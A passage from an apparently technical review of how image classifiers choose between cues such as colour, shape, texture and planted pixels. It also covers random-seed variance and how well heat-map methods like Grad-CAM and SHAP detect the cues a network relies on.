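Hermann and Lampinen used their generated images to study how a network's preference among features relates to the information it contains before training. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify objects by shape, texture or colour, with seven classes for each feature. In the first experiments the three features were unrelated, so only one predicted the label. They then trained probes on the upper layers to recover all three.

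In a second set of images, many copies of a small letter form a large one. The large letter serves as the shape and the small one as the texture. A probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified each with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. For an untrained ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25%. On the coloured objects, colour was the easiest feature to decode from untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture.

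Training made the feature that defined the label easier to decode, unless a probe could already decode it perfectly. It made the other features harder to decode, though accuracy stayed above chance. A network trained to name shapes therefore loses some but not all of its initial colour information.

Hermann and Lampinen next made two features each predict the label perfectly. When colour and shape always matched, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet, and shape much less so. In two of the three layers they examined, shape was even harder to decode than before training. When shape and texture matched, shape was easier to decode, and texture in the last convolutional layer was harder to decode than before training. In ResNet-50, the order from most to least decodable was also colour, shape, texture, as it was in the untrained networks. As with the drawn heads, the probes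 used images in which the features were unrelated.

Training did little to make a feature easier to decode when it predicted the label only some of the time. The researchers made one feature define the label and varied how often a second feature matched the label. When the second feature matched up to about 80% of the time, it was no easier to decode than in an untrained network, and often harder. Only at 90% did it become slightly easier.

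These experiments measure how easily each feature can be decoded from a network, not which feature the network prefers to use. A conflict test of preference would be simple to add, since the image generator can draw a triangle in the colour that went with squares. The ranking of colour, then shape, then texture may also depend on how the researchers drew the features, so it would be unsafe to treat it as general. Their textures came in rotated versions on shapes up to 128 pixels wide, and shape was easier to decode than texture, whereas ImageNet networks often classify by texture when the two conflict.

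### A digit above a vehicle

Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Researchers had mostly treated it as an advantage, because a simple rule is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training set. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the bias could also make a network ignore useful cues.

One task used images that each combined a handwritten digit from MNIST with a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class had a zero above a car, and every image in the other had a one above a truck. The images were 64 pixels high and 32 wide, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The digit is the simpler cue, but the vehicle is also a good one, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when classifying the vehicles alone.

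Shah and colleagues tested which half of the image a network used by replacing one half with the same half of a randomly chosen image, so a zero might appear above a truck. The replacement looks as natural as the original, so this test avoids the damage that blurring or masking can do. Accuracy falls to 50% if the network depends entirely on the replaced half, and stays the same if the network ignores it.

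The researchers tested the convolutional networks GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121. Each classified the ordinary images with 100% accuracy. Replacing the digits shuffled the networks' scores between the two classes, while replacing the vehicles left the distribution of scores essentially unchanged. The networks had learned to classify the images by the digit and had learned nothing usable about the vehicle.

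The scores matter here because accuracy alone can't distinguish a network that ignores the vehicle from one that gives it a small weight. A randomly replaced half agrees with the other half in 50% of images and conflicts with it in the rest. Suppose a network is always right when the halves agree and follows the digit in a share c of the conflicts. Its accuracy is then 1 − c/2 with random digits and ½ + c/2 with random vehicles. Both accuracies depend only on c, and a network that gave the vehicle a small weight could also reach 50% and 100%. But its scores would shift whenever the vehicle changed, and Shah and colleagues found almost no shift.

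The researchers also searched for a single small pattern of pixel changes that would make DenseNet-121 misclassify many images. By their measure of its size, 99.3% of the pattern they found was in the digit half of the images.

The network probably ignores the trucks so completely because learning the digit leaves little gradient for learning anything else. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient from each image is proportional to the probability the network assigns to the wrong label. This probability starts at about 0.5. Once learning the digit has reduced it to 0.001, the gradient for learning to recognise trucks is 500 times smaller.

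These images are an extreme case because zeros and ones differ in a very simple way and always appear in the same half of the image, while cars and trucks vary in colour, angle and background. The result shows that a network can ignore a cue that is 95% accurate on its own, but it doesn't show how often two cues in photographs differ this much in difficulty.

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks on the same images in successive rounds, modifying gradient descent to force each new network to learn something different. Probes recovered the vehicle from the middle layers much better in late rounds than in early ones. The architecture can therefore represent the vehicle even when the digit is present, so the neglect of the vehicle that Shah and colleagues found is largely a result of ordinary training.

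### An easy cue that is less reliable

A network that prefers the easier of two equally reliable cues loses no accuracy on ordinary test images. Hermann and Lampinen also built a case in which it does lose accuracy. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones instead of an image. Half of the list carried an easy cue, which a single weighted sum could extract. The other half carried a hard cue, which depended on whether two entries were equal. No weighted sum can compute this, because neither entry predicts the cue on its own.

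The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time. The researchers varied how often the easy cue matched the label, from 50%, which is useless, to 100%, and trained a small fully connected network on 256 examples. When the easy cue was useless, the network learned the hard one, so 256 examples were enough to learn it. But when the easy cue was right 80% of the time, the network preferred it, even though following it alone would score only 80%. The two cues erred independently, so the best rule was to always follow the hard cue, which would score 90%.

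The researchers measured both how well each cue could be decoded from the network and whether the network used it. They could decode the easy cue fairly well even when it was useless, but the hard cue only when the network relied on it. A probe with an extra layer did little better. Successful decoding may therefore be better evidence of use for a cue that takes several steps to compute than for colour, which even random filters preserve.

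Shah and colleagues obtained a similar result with 50 cues. They measure a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces are needed in the boundary that best separates the classes. Their simplest cue needed one piece but predicted the class correctly only 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 always predicted it correctly but needed six pieces, because the two classes alternated in seven bands along it. Fully connected networks of six sizes scored 94% to 95% on new data, and randomising the simple cue reduced their accuracy to chance. When trained on data without the simple cue, the same networks learned the complex cues and scored 100%.

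Training scores in that experiment ranged from 98.4% to 99.9%, well above what the simple cue alone allows. The networks must have fitted most of the exceptions individually, in a way that did not carry over to new data, instead of switching to one of the 49 cues that fit every example.

### Predictivity and availability

"Easy" has meant several things so far, including that a cue is linear, that it can be decoded at the start of training, and that it has a simple decision boundary. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) independently varied how well a cue predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it.

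Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core cue, which is the more reliable one. Each number is normally distributed around yμ with a standard deviation of 1. The predictivity of a cue is the probability that its sign gives the label:

ρ = P(y = sign(z)) = Φ(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A predictivity of 0.9 requires μ = 1.28, and 0.85 requires μ = 1.04.

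Availability concerns how the hidden number enters the input. The researchers multiplied each z by an amplification α and by a random direction w in a space of 100 dimensions, then added the two results:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Raising α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without making it more predictive of the label. Other experiments varied nesting, in which a cue passes through one or more layers of a random network before it is added to the input. The trained network must undo those layers to recover the cue.

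To measure the preference, they tested each trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. Their score, called reliance, is 1 for a network that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core cue. If the network is right whenever the cues agree, the score equals 2c − 1, where c is the share of conflicting combinations in which it follows the shortcut. The score is therefore what this report calls a preference. Even the best possible classifier gives the weaker cue some weight, so the shortcut bias is the network's score minus that classifier's score.

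The core cue had a predictivity of 0.9 throughout. When the shortcut was equally predictive, an eight-layer network relied more on whichever cue was more amplified. With enough amplification, the network relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core cue. With the amplification ratio fixed at 64 and the shortcut's predictivity at 0.85, deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut. When both cues were equally amplified, the network relied more on a shallowly nested cue than on a deeply nested one.

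A network with a positive bias can still follow the shortcut in fewer than half of the conflicting combinations. At a predictivity of 0.85, the best classifier follows the shortcut in about 16% of them. At the same predictivity, a network with a bias of 0.53, like one the researchers use as an illustration, would follow it in about 43%, which is far too often but still less than half. The bias would have to exceed 0.67 for the network to follow the shortcut more often than the more reliable cue.

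Hermann and colleagues then ran the test on images with a convolutional network, ResNet-18. Each image contained a circle and a square at random positions, and the colour of each object encoded one of the hidden numbers. The circle was the shortcut, and its area ranged from 400 to 2,000 pixels. When the two colours were equally predictive, the bias towards the circle grew with its size. When the circle had four times its original area, the network was biased towards it even if its colour was less predictive than the square's.

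ResNet-18 averages its final feature maps over all positions, which may explain part of this effect. An object with four times the area can affect more of the averaged positions, even though its colour carries no extra information. The same reasoning applies to a background, which usually covers more of a photograph than the object does.

### Why non-linear networks favour the available cue

Networks without activation functions, which can only compute weighted sums, showed relatively little bias in the experiments with 100-dimensional inputs. A single hidden layer with ReLU or a similar function was enough to produce the bias. Hermann and colleagues offer a theoretical account based on the neural tangent kernel, an approximation of how very wide networks learn. They derive that the output of a two-layer ReLU network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product αμ.

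This formula gives the extra amplification a cue needs to make up for lower predictivity. Since μ is 1.28 for a predictivity of 0.9 and 1.04 for 0.85, a cue at 0.85 would overtake one at 0.9 once it had 1.24 times the amplification. A cue at 0.7, with μ = 0.52, would need 2.4 times. The exact figures are not very reliable, because the derivation assumes that the cues vary little within each class, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of the researchers' measure.

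Their theorem that linear networks are unbiased is weaker than it sounds. The measure compares the learned function with the function learned after a slight change in a cue's amplification. In the approximation, this change can only scale a linear network's function up or down, so the measure is zero for both cues however much the network relies on each. The function itself weights each hidden number by α²μ, which favours the amplified cue, as in the two-weight model at the start of this section.

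The experiments with linear networks are better evidence, and they don't contradict the two-weight model. In that model the cues were perfectly redundant, so every pair of weights on a line fitted the data. In the experiments each cue had its own errors, so one weighting was best, and a linear network could compensate for a large signal with a small weight.

An experimenter can set availability (α) and predictivity (ρ) separately in this design, but a score computed from a trained network may mix the two. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses a different measure of availability, taken from the same kind of kernel, and reports that the measure rises when a shortcut predicts the label better. On the bird photographs discussed below, the measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned after another one.

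### How more data can change the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that a network's preference should depend on the number of training images. They treat learning as compression. To send someone the labels of N images, one could send a rule and then correct its errors. The expected cost, apart from a part that is the same for every rule, is

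cost = L + N · D

where L is the length of the rule in bits and D is the number of bits wasted per image because the rule predicts imperfectly. A simple rule has a small L, and a more predictive one has a small D.

Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits and wastes 0.5 bits per image, while a shape rule takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1. The colour rule uses fewer bits in total up to N = (1,100 − 100) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 2,500 images, and the shape rule uses fewer beyond that. If the two rules predict equally well, the terms in D cancel and the simpler rule uses fewer bits at every N. This fits the digits and vehicles, where more images of the same kind would not favour a rule that uses the vehicle.

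Training on more data may not lead a network to learn the rule the experimenter wants. Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of handwritten digits that a network had to sort into smaller or larger than five. The colour of the digit was a simple but unreliable cue. A column of pixels at the edge carried a watermark identifying the source of the image, which helped to predict the label only after the network had memorised many patterns. The theory predicts that as the data grow, the network will switch from using colour to using digit shape, and later to using the watermarks if they add enough information. They report that networks went through the same sequence of solutions as the ideal compressor.

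This theory complicates the two earlier results in which networks used a less reliable cue. Hermann and Lampinen used 256 examples, and with a larger set their networks might have relied more on the hard cue. Shah and colleagues used enough data for networks to learn the complex cues when no others were available, but under this theory, learning a cue takes a different amount of data from abandoning a simpler one for it.

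### The same training with another random seed

The random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in this number. They also took one copy of BiT, a much larger convolutional network pretrained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. They then tested all the copies on heavily corrupted versions of the ImageNet test photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

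| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their scores on pixelated ones varied more than 20 times as much. Chance variation in a sample of 50,000 photographs would account for a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. Accuracy on the ordinary test set was a poor predictor of accuracy on the corrupted ones, so a researcher could not have picked out the more robust copies in advance.

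Pixelation removes fine detail, so these results suggest that the copies depended on fine detail to different degrees. The results don't identify which cues each copy used. A conflict or suppression test on each of the 50 copies would show whether, say, the preference for texture also varies with the seed.

Networks with equal accuracy can still disagree on many individual images. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of the ImageNet photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%. The BiT copies all started from the same pretrained weights, so the BiT figures probably understate how much separately pretrained copies would differ.

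A slightly higher test score is not a good reason to choose one seed over another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites work by Jordan in which seeds that did better on one test set did no better, on average, on a second. Starting weights and data order seem to matter about equally. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) varied each over three seeds and found effects that were often 10 percentage points or more on data unlike the training set, but no effect on ordinary test accuracy.

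The two-weight model shows how the preferred cue can vary between seeds in some experiments and stay consistent in others, as it did when all four of the networks that Shah and colleagues trained followed the digit. The smaller the difference in availability between the cues, the more the outcome depends on the random starting weights. If those weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the trained model follows colour in more than 99.9% of runs when the colour signal is twice as large as the shape signal, but in about 74% when it is only 10% larger.

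D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the data reward a shortcut, and they expect identically trained networks to share the same faults in the second case. But agreement between seeds is no evidence that the data determined the rule. The digit and vehicle data left the rule open, at least among rules that read the digit correctly, and the networks still agreed because they had the same strong bias.

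Measuring a weak preference also takes more than a few seeds. If each run has a 74% chance of following colour, all five runs will follow it about 22% of the time, and the preference will look absolute. Hermann and Lampinen averaged over five networks in each condition of their colour and shape tasks, each with different combinations of features held out. They report using the same starting weights across experiments, so the order of colour, shape and texture may not have been tested much against different starting weights. A second architecture gave the same order, which is some reassurance.

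### Larger networks and natural images

Hermann and colleagues looked for the same preferences in photographs. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water, in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18 did better on images where the background matched the bird and much worse on images where it didn't. An ideal classifier's performance would have changed far less. The researchers found the same pattern with celebrity photographs from CelebA, where the label was "attractive" and the extra cue was whether the person was smiling.

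The comparison with an ideal classifier is too demanding, though, because it assumes that a network can identify the bird as reliably as the dataset's designer can. These networks started from random weights and had about 1,200 photographs of birds, which may be too few for that. If a network could identify the bird correctly only 80% of the time, it would be right to rely partly on a background that was correct 90% of the time. A fairer standard would be the accuracy that the same network reaches from the bird alone, with the same number of photographs.

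The next experiment is less open to this objection because the researchers changed the images without changing how well each cue predicted the label. They enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background, or made the background grey, blurred or noisy, and trained at least 500 networks for each kind of change. Networks followed the bird more often when it was larger or when the background was less clear. The same was true of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and given only a new last layer. Pretraining reduced the dependence on the background but did not remove it.

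The suppression tests by Burgert and colleagues suggest that these preferences weaken in richer data. On ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 used more than one cue and depended little on colour, the feature that dominated in the generated images. Few ImageNet classes have a distinctive colour, so an available cue seems to lose its advantage when it predicts the class poorly. Shah and colleagues found that networks ignored one cue completely, but this probably requires another cue that is much simpler and predicts the class almost perfectly.

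The evidence on network size is mixed. In the experiments with hidden numbers, deeper networks were more biased towards the available cue. BiT is larger than ResNet-50, and its predictions differed less from seed to seed. Its accuracy varied less on pixelated photographs but more on low-contrast ones. BiT also had far more training data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size. Training networks of several sizes on the circles and squares, with the same images and many seeds for each size, could isolate it.

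The question is also harder to pose for natural images, because nobody can list every cue in a photograph and rank the cues by difficulty. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers have demonstrated extreme simplicity bias on partly artificial images because there is no general definition of a feature. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a frequency-based measure that does not require a ranked list of cues, and uses it to study how the role of the bias differs between image tasks. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can do harm even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups of images are harder to learn than others.

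Remedies that work on artificial images do not reliably transfer either. Shah and colleagues found that combinations of independently trained networks still depended on the simplest cue. Yunis's modified training did pick out the vehicle from the joined images. But on a harder image classification test, with data unlike the training set, combining networks trained this way worked no better than combining ordinary networks with different random starts. A second method, which penalised networks for treating the same images as similar, improved on the ordinary combination for images but not for language models.

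## Planted cues and whether heat maps find them

A planted cue is a mark or pattern that a researcher adds to ordinary images so that it predicts the label. The rest of the image stays as complicated as before, but the researcher knows at least one thing the network could use. If tests show that the network relies on the cue, the researcher can check whether a heat map highlights it.

### A single pixel that predicts the class

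Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, tested whether convolutional networks have a built-in preference for shape, one that would hold even when another cue predicts the label equally well. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane and horse. They enlarged each photograph from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels and added one of three cues:

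- a single coloured pixel, whose position and colour varied a little around averages that differed between classes
- salt-and-pepper noise, which turned 3% to 6% of the pixels black or white, with a different percentage for each class
- additive noise, which changed the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, with a different average for each class

VGG-16 and ResNet-101, both pretrained on ImageNet, were fine-tuned and then tested with the cue present, with the cues swapped between classes (a conflict test), and with the cue removed (a suppression test). Chance accuracy was 10%.

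| Cue | Present | Swapped | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | Nearly 100% | At or below chance | Near chance, somewhat higher for ResNet-101 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Nearly 100% | At or below chance | Near chance |
| Additive noise | Nearly 100% | Lower, but better than with the noise removed | Near chance |

Malhotra and Bowers (2019), in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, had earlier given every image in a class the same cue. Accuracy was nearly perfect with the cue, zero when the cues were swapped, and at chance without any cue. Random guessing would still be right 10% of the time, so a network that was always wrong when the cues were swapped must have been classifying images by the planted cue.

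Networks trained with additive noise did worse on clean images than on images carrying another class's noise. Malhotra and colleagues infer that the networks needed some noise, so part of the drop in performance in this suppression test may have occurred because clean images were unfamiliar.

In another experiment, the researchers planted the pixel in only three of the ten classes. VGG-16 reached nearly 90% accuracy on the seven unaltered classes, so it had learned to recognise objects in those classes. It did not do the same for the other three, where accuracy was nearly 100% with the pixel and below chance without it. Accuracy fell below chance because every training image without a planted pixel belonged to one of the seven unaltered classes, which made the pixel's absence a cue for those classes.

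Training the network on unaltered photographs first did not protect it either. The researchers trained VGG-16 to nearly 90% accuracy on these photographs, then continued training with the pixel added to every class. Accuracy fell to 0% with swapped pixels and close to chance with none. They describe this as unlearning, but they measured only the network's answers. Shape may still have been decodable from the filters after the last layers stopped using it, which a probe could check. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra (2022) reports that the statistics of new training images drove what a network learned, even after pretraining had given it a shape bias and its convolutional layers were frozen. Frozen filters can't lose information, so in that case the new classifier must have neglected shape information that was still available.

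Malhotra and colleagues also tested a less reliable cue. When 90% of the training images contained the pixel, accuracy on clean images was about 70%, compared with about 90% for a network trained without it. They attribute the drop to continued reliance on the pixel. But, as with the digits and vehicles, images that the network can classify by the easy cue produce little gradient, so it may learn about objects mainly from the 10% without the pixel. Training a network on those images alone would show how much of the 20-point drop comes from having fewer useful examples.

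The researchers largely prevented the effect by replacing the first layer of VGG-16 with 64 fixed Gabor filters. These respond to edges and bars of a particular width and orientation, and neuroscientists use them to model cells in the early visual cortex. With filters tuned to patterns that repeat every 4 or 5 pixels, the single pixel and the salt-and-pepper noise no longer mattered, although additive noise still had some influence. Accuracy on ordinary images was about 70%, compared with the usual 95%, partly because the new network received no colour. The filters make fine detail harder to extract, but they don't create a preference for shape. The researchers acknowledge that a network would still use a planted cue large enough to pass through the filters.

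### How heat maps are made

A person would probably overlook the pixel in these photographs. A heat map is supposed to reveal such a cue by scoring each part of the image, and researchers can compute the scores in several ways.

The input gradient measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the score of a class. For an image x and a class score S, the map is

E = ∂S / ∂x

Suppose the score depends on two pixels, S = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, and their values are 0 and 50. The gradient is (3, 0.1), which is larger for the first pixel, although the whole score of 5 comes from the second. Multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value gives (0, 5), which is how much each pixel contributes to the score. But a black pixel with the value 0 always gets 0 by this method, even if its blackness is the cue.

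Integrated gradients, a related method, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image x̄, such as a black one, to the real image:

E = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + t(x − x̄)) / ∂x dt

SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU, which produces cleaner maps.

Occlusion uses no gradients. The researcher covers a patch p and records the fall in the score:

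O(p) = S(x) − S(x with p covered)

Much like Bubbles, this method intervenes on the input, but it hides one patch at a time. It is slow because covering a 224 × 224 image with separate 16-pixel patches takes 196 runs of the network, and overlapping patches take more.

Class activation mapping (CAM) works on networks that average each of their final feature maps and then compute a weighted sum. If Aₖ(i, j) is the value of map k at row i and column j, and wₖ is its weight for the class, the heat map is

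CAM(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended this to other convolutional networks by using gradients in place of the weights:

αₖ = (1 / Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂S / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

Grad-CAM(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

where Z is the number of positions in a map. The ReLU removes negative values, because the researchers wanted to show only what supports the class.

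Consider an invented network with two final maps of 2 × 2 cells. Map 1 responds to a planted pixel at the top left, and map 2 responds to curved edges:

```
         activations     gradients       average gradient
map 1      4   0         0.8   0.4             0.5
           0   0         0.4   0.4

map 2      0   1        -0.2  -0.2            -0.2
           2   3        -0.2  -0.2
```

The top-left cell gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 0 = 2. The other three get −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, which the ReLU replaces with 0. The heat map correctly highlights the top left but does not show that the curved edges count against the class.

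Suppose instead that a response in map 1 raises the class score only at the top left and lowers it elsewhere, with gradients of 0.9, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3. Their average is 0, so Grad-CAM gives map 1 a weight of 0 and the heat map is blank. But if the rest of the network is linear, the planted pixel adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to the score. Grad-CAM could fail this way on VGG-16, which has separate weights for each position after its last convolutional layer, and position was one of the properties that distinguished the planted pixels.

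Even when Grad-CAM highlights the right place, it is as coarse as other class activation maps. VGG-16's last convolutional maps have 14 × 14 cells, so a Grad-CAM heat map could show the area around a planted pixel but not the exact pixel.

### Scoring a map against a known answer

One way to evaluate heat maps is to check whether they locate the object. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the brightest region of each map and compared it with a box that people had drawn around the object. For the same VGG-16 network, the error was 56.5% with Grad-CAM and 61.1% with gradient maps. This test assumes that a network recognises an object from the object itself. If a network recognised wolves by the snow around them, an accurate map would highlight the snow, and the test would count that as an error.

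Another common test removes the pixels with the highest scores and measures how much the output changes. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that this test wrongly treats a feature as useless when another feature is enough to determine the answer.

A planted cue avoids both problems if the network uses it. A cue can predict the label perfectly without the network using it. In an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, the background always matched the label, and its creators took the background to be the correct answer for a heat map. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on these images, it could classify them accurately from the background alone, the animal alone or both.

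To address this, they made every other cue useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, with equal probability. They then altered every image with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark, and left the negative ones unchanged. Because the bird no longer predicts the label, a network that doesn't use the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50%, and less than one chance in 10⁴⁰ of scoring 95% on the 200 test images. More generally, if each image keeps its original label with probability r, the highest expected accuracy without the alteration is the larger of r and 1 − r.

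A heat map for such a network should put all its weight on the altered region F. If sᵢ is the score of pixel i, the share it puts there is

Attr%(F) = Σ |sᵢ| over the pixels in F / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

The researchers trained 100 copies of ResNet-34, each on a random pair of species and one of five alterations: blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise or a watermark. They analysed the 70% of models that scored above 95%. None of the five heat-map methods they tested, which included input gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, consistently put nearly all its weight on the altered region. SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution over many combinations of regions, did best. It put an average of 69% of its weight on the altered region where that region covered 40% of the image. A random map would put 40% there, so SHAP's average was (69 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 48% of the way from a random map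 to a perfect one.

A score of 100% may be too much to expect. Grad-CAM's large cells extend past the edge of a small watermark, and a network that detects watermarks perfectly may still be slightly sensitive to changes elsewhere. But on average, SHAP put nearly a third of its weight on parts of the image that did not predict the label.

The correct region must also include places where a cue could have appeared. A network can classify a bird as negative because the watermark is missing, as VGG-16 apparently did when the planted pixel was absent. In that case, a heat map that highlights the empty corner where the watermark would have been is correct. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier evaluations often counted such maps as wrong.

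In 2023, astronomers trained a network twice on an artificial dataset, and it reached near-perfect accuracy both times. Grad-CAM heat maps covered the central artifact, the part that mattered, unevenly and gave some weight to unimportant features. The uneven coverage could be accurate, because a network may need only one side of an artifact to recognise it. The weight on unimportant features is better evidence that the maps are faulty.

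Researchers can also test whether a method ranks features correctly without specifying the ideal map. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared maps between pairs of networks and pairs of images for which the relative importance of a feature was meant to be known. Some methods were more likely than others to exaggerate a feature's importance. Zhou and colleagues object that this design, too, relies on an unproven assumption, because if the background perfectly predicts the label, the network need not use an object that also predicts it.

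### Randomising the weights and the labels

A heat map should change when the network it describes changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. The tests used Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

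Heat maps from input gradients and Grad-CAM changed as the network lost what it had learned. Those from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. For a picture of a bird, they still showed the bird's outline. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

After the top layers were given random weights, the signs of the scores from integrated gradients and gradient times input no longer matched the original maps, but the bird was still visible because both methods multiply by the image. If an image is black except for a white digit, multiplying it by random numbers still gives a picture of the digit.

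In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. The networks' accuracy on new images was no better than chance. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. The guided backpropagation map changed too, but it still highlighted most of the digit, so an analyst could have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

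*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these outcomes depend on the images. When a picture contains only one object, there is little else to highlight, so maps from a trained network and a random one may look alike. The researchers therefore put two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and the maps differed visibly from those of a random network.

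The reply weakens the case for rejecting guided backpropagation outright, but it concerns the choice between objects in different places. The original finding still matters for questions such as whether a network uses a bird's outline or its plumage, because guided backpropagation will draw the bird's outline even for a network that has learned nothing.

### Cues that nobody is looking for

Heat maps would be most useful for finding a cue that the researcher does not suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class, then trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50.

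To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they took images that it did not assign to that class, added the cue and counted how many answers changed to the class. If 180 of 200 did, the score would be 0.90. They required a score above 0.85 for a network that relied on the cue, and below 0.1 on every cue for a normal network. They then compared heat maps by their visual similarity:

| Maps compared | What high similarity means |
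|---|---|
| Cue-reliant network on images with the cue, against an ideal map of the cue | The method finds a known cue |
| Cue-reliant and normal networks on images without the cue | The maps give no warning of the problem |
| Normal and cue-reliant networks on images with the cue | The method raises false alarms |

When the researchers knew which cue to look for, heat maps could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. On images without the cue, the maps did not conclusively distinguish a cue-reliant network from a normal one. They also highlighted cues that a normal network did not use. Two other kinds of explanation gave similarly poor results for unknown cues. One measures how sensitive a class is to a user-defined concept, and the other ranks the training images by their influence on an answer.

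Heat maps could find the hospital tag, but they are least necessary for that cue. A researcher who suspects a tag can add it to other images and count how many of the model's answers change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to establish whether the model relied on it. This test shows directly whether the tag affects the output, and it works just as well for a blurred background.

The comparison for unknown cues is strict, though, because it uses only images without the cue, so a map has no tag to highlight. A hospital engineer with access to the training set could look at maps of the affected class, where the tag would be present, and might notice that many were bright in the same corner. A blurred background would be harder to notice this way.

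*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more favourably that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation. Such evaluations depend on knowing which networks are faulty. A measurable difference between the maps of a faulty network and a normal one is less useful to someone who has only one network.

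### Whether people notice the cue

Adebayo and colleagues also tested explanations in a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, and gave their reasons. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, some saw one of the other two kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the classifier's answers.

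Only the concept-based method helped people detect that a network relied on the cue, and only when they had received the warning and the cue was visible. Heat maps could highlight a known tag but did not reliably lead people to reject the network, so they did worse with people than the comparison of images had suggested.

In Two4Two, a dataset of computer-generated abstract animals, the position of the arms is meant to determine the label, but the experimenter can make colour and rotation predict it too. These cues overlap, much like the hair and outline of the drawn heads, so a heat map that highlights the arms could reflect either their position or their colour.

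In *Two4Two* (2021), which introduced the dataset, 30 people examined a network using a simple method based on example images. 83% correctly said that the network used the arms, but only 43% noticed the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. Most also correctly rejected two irrelevant properties, posture (90%) and background (83%), so they were not agreeing with every suggestion. With 30 people, the sampling error for each bias figure is about 18 percentage points.

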